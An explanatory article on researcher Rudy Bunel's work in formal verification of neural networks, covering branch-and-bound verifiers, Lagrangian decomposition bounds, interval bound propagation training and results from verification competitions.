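# Rudy Bunel: from neural network verification at Oxford to Google DeepMind

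## Education, Oxford doctorate and route to DeepMind

Rudy Bunel is a machine learning researcher who works on the formal verification of neural networks, proving mathematically that a network meets a stated requirement. He completed a doctorate at the University of Oxford in 2019 and has since published with researchers at Google DeepMind. Those papers were at first on verification and more recently on watermarks, hidden signals that let software recognise AI-generated text and images. Little has been published about his life, and most of the dates in his career come from his thesis record, the author lists of his papers and a few acknowledgements.

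### Networks, specifications and proof

A post office machine can use a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. A camera turns each digit into a grid of, for example, 28 by 28 grey values between 0 and 1, and the network turns those 784 numbers into ten scores, one for each possible digit. The machine picks the digit with the highest score and uses it to route the letter. The network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and in many networks applies a function called ReLU, max(x, 0). ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so the unit is either passing or blocked. A training procedure adjusts the weights over thousands of labelled examples until the scores come out right.

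Such a reader can do very well on new envelopes, yet it may read an 8 as a 2 if the grey values change by amounts a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A postal service that wants a guarantee against this has to state exactly what it requires, for example that for every image whose grey values each differ from those of this 8 by at most 0.1, the score for "8" is higher than the other nine scores. This requirement is called a specification, or property. In general, for a network f, a set C of allowed inputs and a condition P on the output, a specification has the form "for every x in C, P(f(x)) holds". Formal verification means proving this statement or finding an x in C for which it fails.

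Testing cannot do the same job because the set C is far too large. Even if each grey value had only two settings, there would be 2^784 images to try, a number with 237 digits. Testers therefore try a sample of images or search for errors with an automated attack, and both methods can miss errors. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which Bunel co-wrote, gives an example with a digit reader of this kind. The team attacked an image of an eight with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that most weakens the right answer. After 200 steps and 10 random restarts, with changes of at most 0.1, the network still read the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network read as a two.

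The ReLUs make proof possible. Once each ReLU is fixed as either passing or blocked, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can find its lowest value exactly. But the number of combinations can double with every ReLU added. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

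### The doctorate

Neither the thesis record nor Bunel's page in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists any education before Oxford. The French archive HAL also lists no institution for him in its entry for one of his earliest papers, *Detection of Pedestrians at Far distance* (Bunel, Davoine and Xu, 2016), so these sources don't establish where he first studied. The paper showed that the image features then commonly used to detect pedestrians work badly on small, distant figures. Bunel and his colleagues trained a network to learn its own features, and it beat existing methods by more than 10% in miss rate on a standard benchmark.

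At Oxford, Bunel belonged to the Department of Engineering Science and its Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL) group. The group designs and analyses optimization algorithms with uses in computer vision and machine learning. The University of Oxford's *Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL)* page lists neural network verification as one example. Lu (2021), his joint first author on the 2019 branch-and-bound paper, thanked "Rudy" among the OVAL members for discussions in reading groups.

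Bunel earned a DPhil, Oxford's name for the doctorate, with the thesis *Formal verification of neural networks*. A Microsoft Research studentship and a Santander Graduate Scholarship funded his doctorate. Oxford's record shows that he had three supervisors but doesn't name them. A library catalogue entry for the thesis lists "Kumar, P" as a contributor, evidently M. Pawan Kumar, who supervised Lu's doctorate and co-wrote most of Bunel's student papers. A page of Philip Torr's Torr Vision Group lists Bunel among its graduated PhD students, so Kumar and Torr are very probably two of the three. Pushmeet Kohli, another frequent co-author, is an obvious guess for the third, but none of these records confirms it. The Torr group's page also lists Kohli and Kumar as former doctoral students, so Bunel joined people who had worked together for years.

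### Early work on programs

Before he worked on verification, Bunel spent much of his time using machine learning to write programs or speed them up. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that a programmer who does not know the data has to write for the worst case. Finding the k-th item of a linked list, in which each item holds the address of the next, normally means walking through all the items before it. If every list the program receives is stored in order in memory, the program can find the item with a single calculation of its address.

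Their method takes a working program and a sample of inputs with the correct outputs. A compiler first translates the program into the weights of a small network, the Controller, without any learning. Each line of code becomes one row of weights, which sets the instruction, the two registers (storage slots) it reads and the register it writes to. A second component, the Machine, carries out the instructions. To make the system trainable, the team replaced every definite value with a probability distribution over possible values, so that a small change in the weights makes a small change in the result. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights step by step to reduce an error score, can then alter the program. The score rises if the program gives a wrong output, fails to halt before a step limit, or stops while the answer in memory is still wrong, and it also rises with every extra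 step.

On a sorting task in which only the start of each array could be out of order, the best learned program took 18 steps on average, against 38 for the original. Of 100 runs from different random seeds, 74% found a program that was faster and still correct. On a linked-list task, the program went from 18 steps to 11, but only 19% of runs improved on the original. On a task of adding 1 to every element of an array, the learned program took 16 steps, against 34 for the researchers' own best solution, because it wrote partly to several memory cells at once, which an ordinary program cannot do.

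Bunel and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that gradient descent makes only local changes and that, for harder programs, it stayed close to where it began. They named combinatorial optimisation, the search among discrete choices, as a more ambitious way forward, and Bunel later used that kind of search in verification work. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) credits the paper with the first trainable form of neural compilation.

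In its next project, which appeared at a conference in 2017, the team edited real programs instead of using probabilistic ones. Superoptimisation is the search for a faster program that does the same job as a given one. An existing tool, Stoke, starts from the compiler's output and proposes random edits, such as deleting an instruction or swapping two. It keeps every edit that lowers a score combining errors and running time, and occasionally keeps a harmful one to avoid getting stuck. Stoke picks all instructions with equal probability. In *Learning to superoptimize programs*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) learned these probabilities from experience by reinforcing choices that had led to improvements.

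They tried this on 25 short bit-manipulation tasks from the book *Hacker's Delight*, training on the even-numbered tasks and testing on the odd-numbered ones. The best program found had on average 53.71% of the starting program's cost with uniform probabilities and 31.51% with learned ones. Hardly any of the gain came from adapting the probabilities to each program, since one fixed set for all programs reached 31.82%. On a more varied set of randomly generated programs the improvement was smaller, from 78.15% to 62.27%. The learned version was also slower, trying about 20,000 edits a second against 60,000 for the original, although in the one case the team plotted in detail, 100 learned steps did better than 400 uniform ones.

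This problem already involved the difference between testing and proof. To check that a rewritten program still does what the original did, Stoke can either run test cases, which gives an approximate answer, or use a symbolic validator, which gives an exact one.

Bunel then worked on neural networks that write programs from examples alone. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and puts down markers. The network receives five pairs of before-and-after grids and must produce a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Ordinary training rewards the network for reproducing one reference program, so it penalises other programs that work equally well. The team first trained the network this way, then switched to reinforcement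 learning, rewarding any program that handled all five pairs and a sixth, hidden one.

With a million training examples, the network's first choice was correct on all six pairs for 77.12% of test problems, up from 71.91%. Exact matches with the reference program fell from 39.94% to 32.17%, as one would expect once training no longer rewarded imitation. With 10,000 examples, accuracy rose from 12.58% to about 25%. Plain reinforcement learning did worse than ordinary training and scored zero on the small set. The gains required a version that compared several likely programs at once.

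Five pairs of grids are also a specification, but only a partial one, because a program can satisfy all five and still fail on another grid. The specifications in Bunel's verification papers, by contrast, cover every allowed input.

In the same years, Bunel and Alban Desmaison, his joint first author on the neural compiler, worked with others on three papers about dense conditional random fields. These models are used to label every pixel of an image.

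### From Oxford to DeepMind

Kohli gave Microsoft Research as his affiliation on both of his 2016 papers with Bunel about programs. By October 2017 he was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, according to the author line of *Neural Program Meta-Induction* (Devlin, Bunel and colleagues, 2017), which studies how a network can learn a new task from a few examples by drawing on related ones. He also gave DeepMind as his affiliation on Bunel's verification papers. As of 2024 he led Google DeepMind's Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit, according to *About me*, the personal page of Ghalebikesabi, a researcher there.

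Bunel's own move is harder to date. He gave Oxford as his address on the 2017 study and the 2018 Karel paper, but according to a footnote in each, he did the work at Microsoft Research. He must have spent time there before October 2017, in a role the footnotes don't specify. In October 2018, before finishing his thesis, he was one of nine co-authors on the DeepMind-led paper by Gowal and colleagues. Its heading lists "DeepMind" once and no separate institution for Bunel, so he could have been an employee, an intern or an outside collaborator. Nearly a year later, he still used an Oxford address on the 2019 branch-and-bound paper, though authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the research. This evidence is consistent with a move around the end of his doctorate but doesn't establish the date.

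### Bunel's case for verification

Bunel set out his reasons for working on verification in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), written with Turkaslan and colleagues. Deep networks had succeeded in many fields, they wrote, but safety-critical industries had been slow to adopt them, mainly because of their reputation as unpredictable black boxes. Developers mostly judged a trained network by its results on data held back from training. The team pointed out the limits of such tests by quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". They argued that anyone who wants to use a network in a self-driving car must be able to verify the behaviour on which safety depends. The 2019 paper opens with almost the same passage.

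In the abstract of *Formal verification of neural networks*, Bunel starts from the fact that people are deploying networks in ever more applications, so the urgency comes from systems already in use. He also stresses the two possible results of an attempt at verification, both useful to an engineer: a proof that the property holds or a concrete case that violates it.

Gowal and colleagues add that researchers had built many defences against one particular attack, and that stronger attacks soon broke them. A proof guarantees that no stronger attack will succeed, at least for the changes the specification covers.

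Because of that last condition, a guarantee about grey values within 0.1 of a known 8 does not cover an 8 on a smudged envelope or one photographed with a new camera. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, the abstract of a talk on joint work with DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team, singles out failures of this kind, which occur when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Someone has to turn each such concern into a precise specification before anyone can prove that a network meets it.

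Bunel makes an engineer's argument about deployed systems. In the thesis abstract and the two introductions, he does not discuss wider dangers from advanced AI. He concedes that verification was far from ready, because existing methods applied to few kinds of network and property and were too slow for networks of industrial size. From 2017 on, he addressed the speed problem by treating verification as a branch-and-bound search.

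## Branch and bound for proving properties of neural networks

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published branch and bound, a general method for solving hard optimisation problems, in 1960. It splits a problem into parts, calculates a limit on the best value each part could contain, and discards the parts that cannot affect the answer. In *A Unified View*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, Bunel and colleagues showed that two leading network verifiers were special cases of this method, and built faster ones. A longer version, the 2019 paper with Jingyue Lu, appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020 and added a method for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are common in computer vision.

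### Turning a property into a minimum

In the postcode example, the network must score "8" above the other nine digits on every image close to a given 8. Bunel and colleagues add layers that subtract each of the other nine scores from the score for "8" and output the smallest difference. The property holds exactly when this single output is positive for every allowed image, so they check whether its minimum over those images is positive. If it is, the minimum is the safety margin. If not, the image that produces the minimum is a counterexample. Conditions joined by "or" work the same way, with the largest difference in place of the smallest. One procedure therefore covers compound properties that earlier work had to break into separate queries.

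Gradient descent cannot settle the question, because it may stop in a dip without revealing whether a deeper one exists elsewhere. Branch and bound keeps a list of parts still to examine, which at first holds only the whole problem, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a part from the list. Bunel's versions take the one with the smallest lower bound.
2. Split it in two, either by halving the range of one input or by fixing one ReLU as blocked in one half and passing in the other.
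3. Bound the minimum in each half. The network's output at any allowed input is an upper bound. A lower bound comes from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows more solutions than the original.
4. Stop with a counterexample if any output found is zero or less. Otherwise discard each half whose lower bound is positive and return the rest to the list.

The method has proved the property once the list is empty. It is a complete verifier, meaning that with enough time it determines whether any property is true or false. In the worst case, it keeps splitting until it has fixed every ReLU. Each remaining part is then a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints.

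### A network with two ReLUs

Both papers work through a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2. It computes

â = x1 + x2 and b̂ = −x1 − x2,

a = max(â, 0) and b = max(b̂, 0),

y = −a − b.

The task is to prove that y > −5. A person can see that b̂ is always −â, so y equals −|x1 + x2| and never falls below −4. A verifier has to reach a similar conclusion mechanically.

Interval arithmetic, the least computationally demanding way to get bounds, pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Both â and b̂ lie between −4 and 4, so a and b lie between 0 and 4, and y is at least −8. This bound is too weak to prove the property because it includes the case where a and b both equal 4, which would require x1 + x2 to be 4 and −4 at once.

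Splitting on the first ReLU removes the problem. In the blocked half, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so y ≥ −4. In the passing half, â is at least 0, so b̂ = −â is at most 0 and b must be 0. Since a is at most 4, y ≥ −4 again, and the verifier can discard both halves. The bound in the passing half depends on keeping the equation b̂ = −â. Interval arithmetic drops this equation, so b could still reach 4 and the lower bound would be −8 even after the split.

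A better relaxation makes the split unnecessary. Ruediger Ehlers devised one for Planet, a verifier he published in 2017. Plotted against its input, a ReLU is a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. If the input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, Planet's relaxation allows every point in the triangle between the bent line and the straight line joining its two ends:

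a ≥ 0, a ≥ â, a ≤ u(â − l)/(u − l).

With l = −4 and u = 4, the last condition becomes a ≤ (â + 4)/2, and likewise b ≤ (b̂ + 4)/2. When the two are added, â and b̂ cancel, leaving a + b ≤ 4 and therefore y ≥ −4. The journal version gives the refined lower bound as −3, which must be a mistake, since x1 = x2 = 2 gives y = −4. However, Planet has to solve linear programs, while interval arithmetic needs only additions and multiplications.

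### Reluplex and Planet as special cases

Reluplex, published by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, and Planet both came from research on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Each looks for a counterexample to the property, which is true if none exists.

Reluplex assigns a value to every quantity in the network, then adjusts the values that violate the network's conditions. On the toy network, it starts with every value at 0. To get y down to −5, it sets a to 1 and b to 4. It then raises b̂ to 4 to agree with b, and moves both inputs to −2 to agree with b̂. That makes â equal to −4, so a should be 0 but is still 1. These adjustments can go on forever, so when Reluplex has had to fix a ReLU too often, it splits that ReLU into a blocked case and a passing case.

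Planet instead assigns ReLUs to "blocked" or "passing" one at a time, and checks after each choice whether its relaxation still allows a counterexample. It has no rule for choosing the next ReLU. It reports a counterexample only after assigning every ReLU, so it cannot stop early if it happens to find one.

As branch-and-bound methods, Planet and Reluplex split the problem in the same way but differ in how they choose which ReLU to split and in their bounds. As far as Bunel and colleagues could tell, neither prioritises any part of the problem. Reluplex replaces Planet's sloped upper bound with a constant one, a ≤ u, which gives a lower bound of −8 on y in the toy network. Both tools also use conflict analysis, which learns which combinations of splits can never succeed.

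A third approach, mixed-integer programming, gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and uses a commercial solver for the whole problem. If the variable may take any value between 0 and 1, the result is exactly Planet's relaxation. Bunel and colleagues built a mixed-integer solver of this kind, MIPplanet, for comparison.

Oxford submitted the conference paper by Bunel and colleagues to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, the national assessment of British university research, describing it as the first to present a unified framework for verifying neural networks. Universities use these submissions to promote their own work, but Oxford's also lists two follow-on papers and two invited tutorials. The framework let the team change one component of a verifier at a time and measure the effect.

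### Better bounds and better splits

One change was to rebuild Planet's relaxation after every split, whereas Planet builds it only once. When a split restricts x1 in the toy network to between 0 and 2, â can go no lower than −2, and the triangle around its ReLU shrinks. In deep networks, these gains accumulate from layer to layer.

The other change was to choose splits more carefully. BaBSB, the best method in the conference paper, splits the inputs, and it chooses each split with a fast bounding method that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had developed for robust optimisation. The method replaces each undecided ReLU with a single straight line and works backwards through the network once, which gives a valid lower bound without solving a linear program. This bound is usually looser than the one a solver would find, though on the toy network it is also −4. For each input, BaBSB computes the fast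 bound for both halves of the split and records the lower of the two. It then makes the split for which this lower value is highest, and only afterwards solves linear programs to get accurate bounds.

BaBSB works for networks with a handful of inputs, but a digit image has 784, so it would have to compute 1,568 quick bounds before every split. In a large network, input splits are also only a small share of the options, because each undecided ReLU can be split too.

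For such networks Bunel and colleagues designed BaBSR, which splits ReLUs and ranks them by a score:

s = | min(r·ν·β, (r − 1)·ν·β) − r·l·max(ν, 0) |, where r = u/(u − l).

Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input, and β is the constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum. The factor ν comes from the backward pass and measures how strongly the unit's output lowers the final result. −r·l is the height of Planet's upper line where the ReLU's input is zero. The true output there is 0, so this height is how far the relaxation can overestimate it. In the toy network, −r·l is 2, β is 0 and ν is 1 for both ReLUs, so both score 2 and either is a good choice.

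The score is an estimate because it ignores how a split affects other units, but one backward pass scores every ReLU in the network. BaBSR also saves time on bounds by solving a linear program only for the final lower bound of each part and using faster methods for the hidden layers. It therefore needs many more splits, but each takes far less time. The team also found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer, where each unit depends on few others, seldom helped, so BaBSR splits that layer only when the other scores are small.

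### The aircraft test

The main test in the conference paper used networks that Katz and colleagues had released for an airborne collision avoidance system. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. It uses five sensor-based inputs to score five possible horizontal manoeuvres and recommends the one with the lowest score. The test had 188 properties, each describing a scenario, and every verifier had one processor core and up to two hours to prove or disprove each property.

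BaBSB settled 98.40% of the properties within one hour. Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, settled 79.26% within two hours. BaBSB reached that share about a hundred times faster.

Bunel and colleagues ran two simpler versions of their method to find out where the gain came from. They also measured how long each method spent on one part of the problem, using a subset of 20 properties.

| Method | Splits | Choice of split | Bounds | Seconds per part |
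|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | ReLUs | no rule | Planet's relaxation, built once | 0.0015 |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | most often repaired | looser relaxation | 0.30 |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | first undecided | Planet's relaxation, rebuilt each time | 1.69 |
| BaB | inputs | widest range | Planet's relaxation, rebuilt each time | 2.11 |
| BaBSB | inputs | best quick bound | Planet's relaxation, rebuilt each time | 1.81 |

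Switching from ReLU splits to input splits (reluBaB to BaB) made little difference by itself. Choosing well which input to split (BaB to BaBSB) cut the number of parts to examine about tenfold. Rebuilding the relaxation also helped a lot, since reluBaB far outperformed Planet with the same kind of split and relaxation. BaBSB spent over a thousand times as long on each part as Planet did, but still performed better because it had so few parts to examine.

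The comparison with the older tools was not quite even. Reluplex and Planet solved their linear programs with the GLPK package, while all the other methods used Gurobi, which the journal paper describes as potentially faster. Gurobi may therefore account for some of the hundredfold speed-up and some of reluBaB's lead over Planet. It does not explain the gain from choosing inputs well, because BaB and BaBSB both used it. The new methods also had no general advantage on easy problems. On 500 properties of a small, shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions, most methods, old and new, finished in about ten seconds, and reluBaB was much slower than the rest.

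### Convolutional digit readers

In the journal version, Bunel and colleagues went on to test two convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, one with 4,804 ReLUs and a reduced one with 1,226. They checked whether changing each pixel's grey value by up to a set amount could change the predicted digit. This limit ranged from 0.11 to 0.14 on the reduced network and from 0.14 to 0.175 on the full one. There were 2,200 properties to check, each with a one-hour time limit.

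Before the main comparison, the team tried the verifiers on easy properties, which MIPplanet could settle within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify, another ReLU-splitting tool, settled none of them in that time, and BaBSB settled only some. The reluBaB method failed because its bounds, the tightest of all, took too long to compute on these networks.

That left BaBSR, MIPplanet and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich. On the full network, BaBSR was clearly the best at every level of difficulty. On the reduced network, it led by a wide margin on easy properties, but its lead shrank as they got harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspected that the BaBSR score becomes unreliable after many splits. BaBSR may never have reached that point on the full network, where linear programs took so long to solve that it could make only a tenth as many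 splits within the hour.

They also built networks, called TwinStream, on which the score works poorly. Each contains two identical copies of a smaller network and subtracts one from the other, so the output is always a fixed positive constant. Every unit has a twin, and fixing one fixes the other, but the score is calculated as if they were independent. On these networks, BaBSR and reluBaB were the weakest of the ReLU-splitting methods, the input-splitting methods did worse still, and MIPplanet performed best.

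### Scaling up

All these networks were tiny, and because the problem is NP-complete, no choice of split is likely to remove the worst case. The method's practical usefulness depends on how often real properties come near that case and how long each bound takes to compute. Bunel and colleagues identified the linear programs as the main bottleneck. A single one took 0.17 seconds on the reduced digit network and more than 2 seconds on the full one. They suggested computing bounds on graphics processors (GPUs), and Bunel later pursued faster bounds in his work on Lagrangian decomposition.

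Other groups did the same. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, mostly replaces linear programs with linear bound propagation, which carries straight-line bounds through the layers on a GPU and resembles the Wong and Kolter shortcut. The "α" part adjusts the slopes of those lines to tighten the bounds, and the "β" part includes the effect of each split in the same calculation. The verifier uses these bounds in a branch-and-bound search, for which the team cites Bunel's 2018 paper.

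α,β-CROWN won the latest edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, as reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In the main track α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems and got one wrong. Close behind came Vibecheck, which also uses branch and bound on a GPU. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

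The aircraft networks are now an easy test. Three tools settled all 186 properties in the competition's version, with a limit of 116 seconds per property, although they had GPUs and Bunel's team had used a single processor core. The image classifier VGG-16 is much larger, with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an aircraft network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

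Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, however. The competition's vision transformers, image models built on the architecture behind today's language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers shrank them for the competition and left out images that were easy to verify or attack. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. A tool called ACT received credit for all 200, but the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The only language network in the competition is a small classifier with 128 hidden units, which receives sentences that a larger model has already turned into numbers.

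Verification can take too long even for networks trained to make proofs easier. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such image classifiers, and 2,994 were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. For one of the wider networks, 14.33% of the properties were unsettled.

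## Faster bounds and verified training at DeepMind

In March 2019, DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group published *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), its plan for finding and removing bugs in neural networks. The group counted any departure from the specification as a bug. It proposed to search for worst-case failures, train networks to meet their specifications, and prove that they do. In software agents that learn by trial and error, the search had already found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to uncover. Some agents that matched people on average at navigating mazes could not solve certain very simple ones.

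The group had seven members, including Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Sven Gowal and Robert Stanforth. The post names Bunel as one of 14 DeepMind contributors from outside the group. Dvijotham became his most frequent co-author at DeepMind, and dblp lists 13 joint papers between 2018 and 2024. Bunel also published often with two researchers from Oxford, M. Pawan Kumar and Alessandro De Palma. Kumar had been a co-author since Bunel's student days and was at Google DeepMind by 2023. De Palma was a doctoral student when he and Bunel began publishing together.

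### Lagrangian decomposition

Branch and bound needs a lower bound for every part of the problem, and solving linear programs to get those bounds was its bottleneck. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020), Bunel, De Palma and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solver used for these programs. Bunel and De Palma, both listed at Oxford, were equal first authors, and the other five included Dvijotham, Kohli and Kumar.

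A linear program for a whole network is slow to solve because each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the solver has to treat all the layers together. The new method cuts these links:

1. Make two copies of every value that enters a ReLU. One belongs to the part of the network that computes the value, the other to the part that uses it.
2. Drop the rule that the copies must be equal. Instead, add a price ρ times their difference (second copy minus first) to the quantity being minimised.
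3. Find the minimum for each part separately and add up the results. The total is a lower bound.
4. Change each price in proportion to the difference that remains between its two copies, and return to step 3.

The toy network from the previous section, where â = x1 + x2, b̂ = −â and y = −a − b, shows how this works. If â′ and b̂′ are the second copies, the quantity to minimise is

−a − b + ρ₁(â′ − â) + ρ₂(b̂′ − b̂).

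Each ReLU can now be handled separately. Planet's relaxation confines its input and output to a triangle, and a linear function over a triangle always reaches its minimum at a corner. The corners here are at inputs −4, 0 and 4, where a ReLU with multiplier ρ contributes −4ρ, 0 and 4ρ − 4.

With both Lagrange multipliers at 0, each ReLU contributes −4 and the bound is −8, no better than interval arithmetic. The second copies are then both 4. If the first part gives x1 = x2 = 0, the first copies are both 0, so each pair differs by 4. A step of one eighth of that difference raises both multipliers to 0.5. Each ReLU now contributes −2, the terms in â and b̂ cancel, and the bound is −4, the true minimum. Stopping halfway, with both multipliers at 0.25, would give a bound of −6, which is looser but still correct.

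Any choice of Lagrange multipliers gives a valid bound. When a real input passes through the network, the two copies of each value are equal, so the multiplier terms vanish and the expression equals y. The method minimizes over a set that includes every real output, so the minimum cannot be higher than the lowest real output. A verifier can therefore stop as soon as the bound is good enough, whereas many linear-programming methods give no valid bound until they finish.

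The method also suits GPUs. Solving the separate parts uses the same multiplications as a network's forward and backward passes, which GPUs already do quickly. Since the ReLUs no longer depend on each other, one GPU can work on several hundred linear programs at once.

In 2018, Dvijotham and others published a related method that splits the network into smaller pieces. Bunel and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, their own bound is never looser when both methods use the same Lagrange multipliers. The quick bound of Wong and Kolter, used in BaBSB, corresponds to one fixed choice of multipliers, so the new method can start there and improve on it. The team wrote two solvers. One updates the multipliers in the simple way described above. The other, called proximal, also penalises the squared difference between copies, which lets it calculate the best step size.

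They tested the bounds inside BaBSR on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each property had a one-hour time limit. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out.

| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 2,036 s, 36.4% | 3,119 s, 80.0% | 2,997 s, 73.6% |
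| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,589 s, 10.6% | 2,912 s, 50.7% | 3,007 s, 54.0% |
| BaBSR with the 2018 method | 427 s, 6.5% | 1,049 s, 20.0% | 509 s, 9.6% |
| BaBSR with decomposition, simple solver | 377 s, 5.8% | 920 s, 18.0% | 390 s, 7.2% |
| BaBSR with decomposition, proximal solver | 369 s, 5.8% | 891 s, 18.0% | 385 s, 6.8% |

Much of the gain over Gurobi may come from hardware, since Gurobi ran on one processor core and the last three methods ran on a GPU. Bunel and colleagues conceded that this might look unfair, but argued that being able to use a GPU is a large part of the method's advantage. The 2018 method is a better comparison because it ran on the same hardware. The proximal solver took 14% to 24% less time than that method. In a separate test of single bounds, both new solvers gave tighter bounds than the 2018 method in the same time. Gurobi's bounds were the tightest but took far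 longer to compute.

De Palma and Bunel, as first and second authors, developed the method further in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). Its main weakness is that it treats each ReLU independently, ignoring how they interact. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by splitting a deep network into many two-layer ones, and got tighter bounds in less time. The leading verifiers have since settled on linear bound propagation, as in α,β-CROWN, and use Lagrange multipliers only for extra constraints, according to De Palma (2026) in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

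Bunel was also sixth of eleven authors on a 2020 paper that used semidefinite programming to certify networks trained without verification in mind. This kind of relaxation can be tighter but is much larger.

### Training with intervals

Verification also becomes easier if the network itself changes. Gowal and colleagues, with Bunel as fourth of nine authors after Gowal, Dvijotham and Stanforth, trained networks on their own interval bounds. The technique, interval bound propagation, describes the range of each value by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the width of the range. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

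μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The new range runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′, and applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range that enters the next layer. In the toy network, a and b both have centre 2 and radius 2, and both output weights are −1. The output therefore has centre −4 and radius 4, a range from −8 to 0. The radii always add up and never cancel, which is why the bounds are loose. But they cost only about as much as running the network twice, so a training procedure can compute them at every step.

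For each training image, the procedure works out the worst scores the ranges allow, with the right class at its lowest and every other class at its highest. It then minimises

L = κ · ℓ(actual scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores),

where ℓ is the usual penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. The weight κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and typically falls to 0.5. Meanwhile the permitted change to each pixel rises slowly from 0 to its target. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual rise necessary. They often set the target above the level they meant to test, and their best network for changes of 0.3 to handwritten digits had trained on changes of 0.4.

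They measured verified error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong or for which the verifier cannot prove that the answer is safe. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, interval training lowered the best published verified error from 3.67% to 2.23% for changes of up to 0.1, and from 19.32% to 8.05% for changes of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the best published figure from 78.22% to 67.96% for changes of up to 8/255, or 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, but did not beat the best published result for changes of up to 2/255. Later methods have improved on these 2018 results.

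The success of such crude bounds was surprising, since earlier research had suggested that better training required tighter ones. They work because the network adapts to them during training. On the digits with changes of 0.3, intervals alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, almost the same as the 8.05% from a far slower exact solver. Training was also fast, with one pass over the digits taking 3.5 seconds for a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for Wong and Kolter's approach.

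However, the CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of 8/255 misclassified 50.51% of unaltered images, compared with 16.66% for an ordinary network. The team also trained a network on a reduced-size version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Its verified error was 93.87%, better than the 99.9% of random guessing, but it misclassified 84.04% of unaltered images.

### Mixing attacks and intervals

Adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy less than interval training does. At each step, it alters the training images to try to fool the network, then trains the network to classify the altered versions correctly. An attack can miss the worst image, so the resulting loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, while the interval loss is an upper bound. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove that they are robust.

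De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) combined the two in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Bunel was second of six authors, followed by Dvijotham, Kumar, Stanforth and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London. They called a family of losses "expressive" if one coefficient, α, moves it continuously from the adversarial loss at 0 to the interval loss at 1. The simplest example is a weighted average:

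L = (1 − α) · L_adversarial + α · L_interval.

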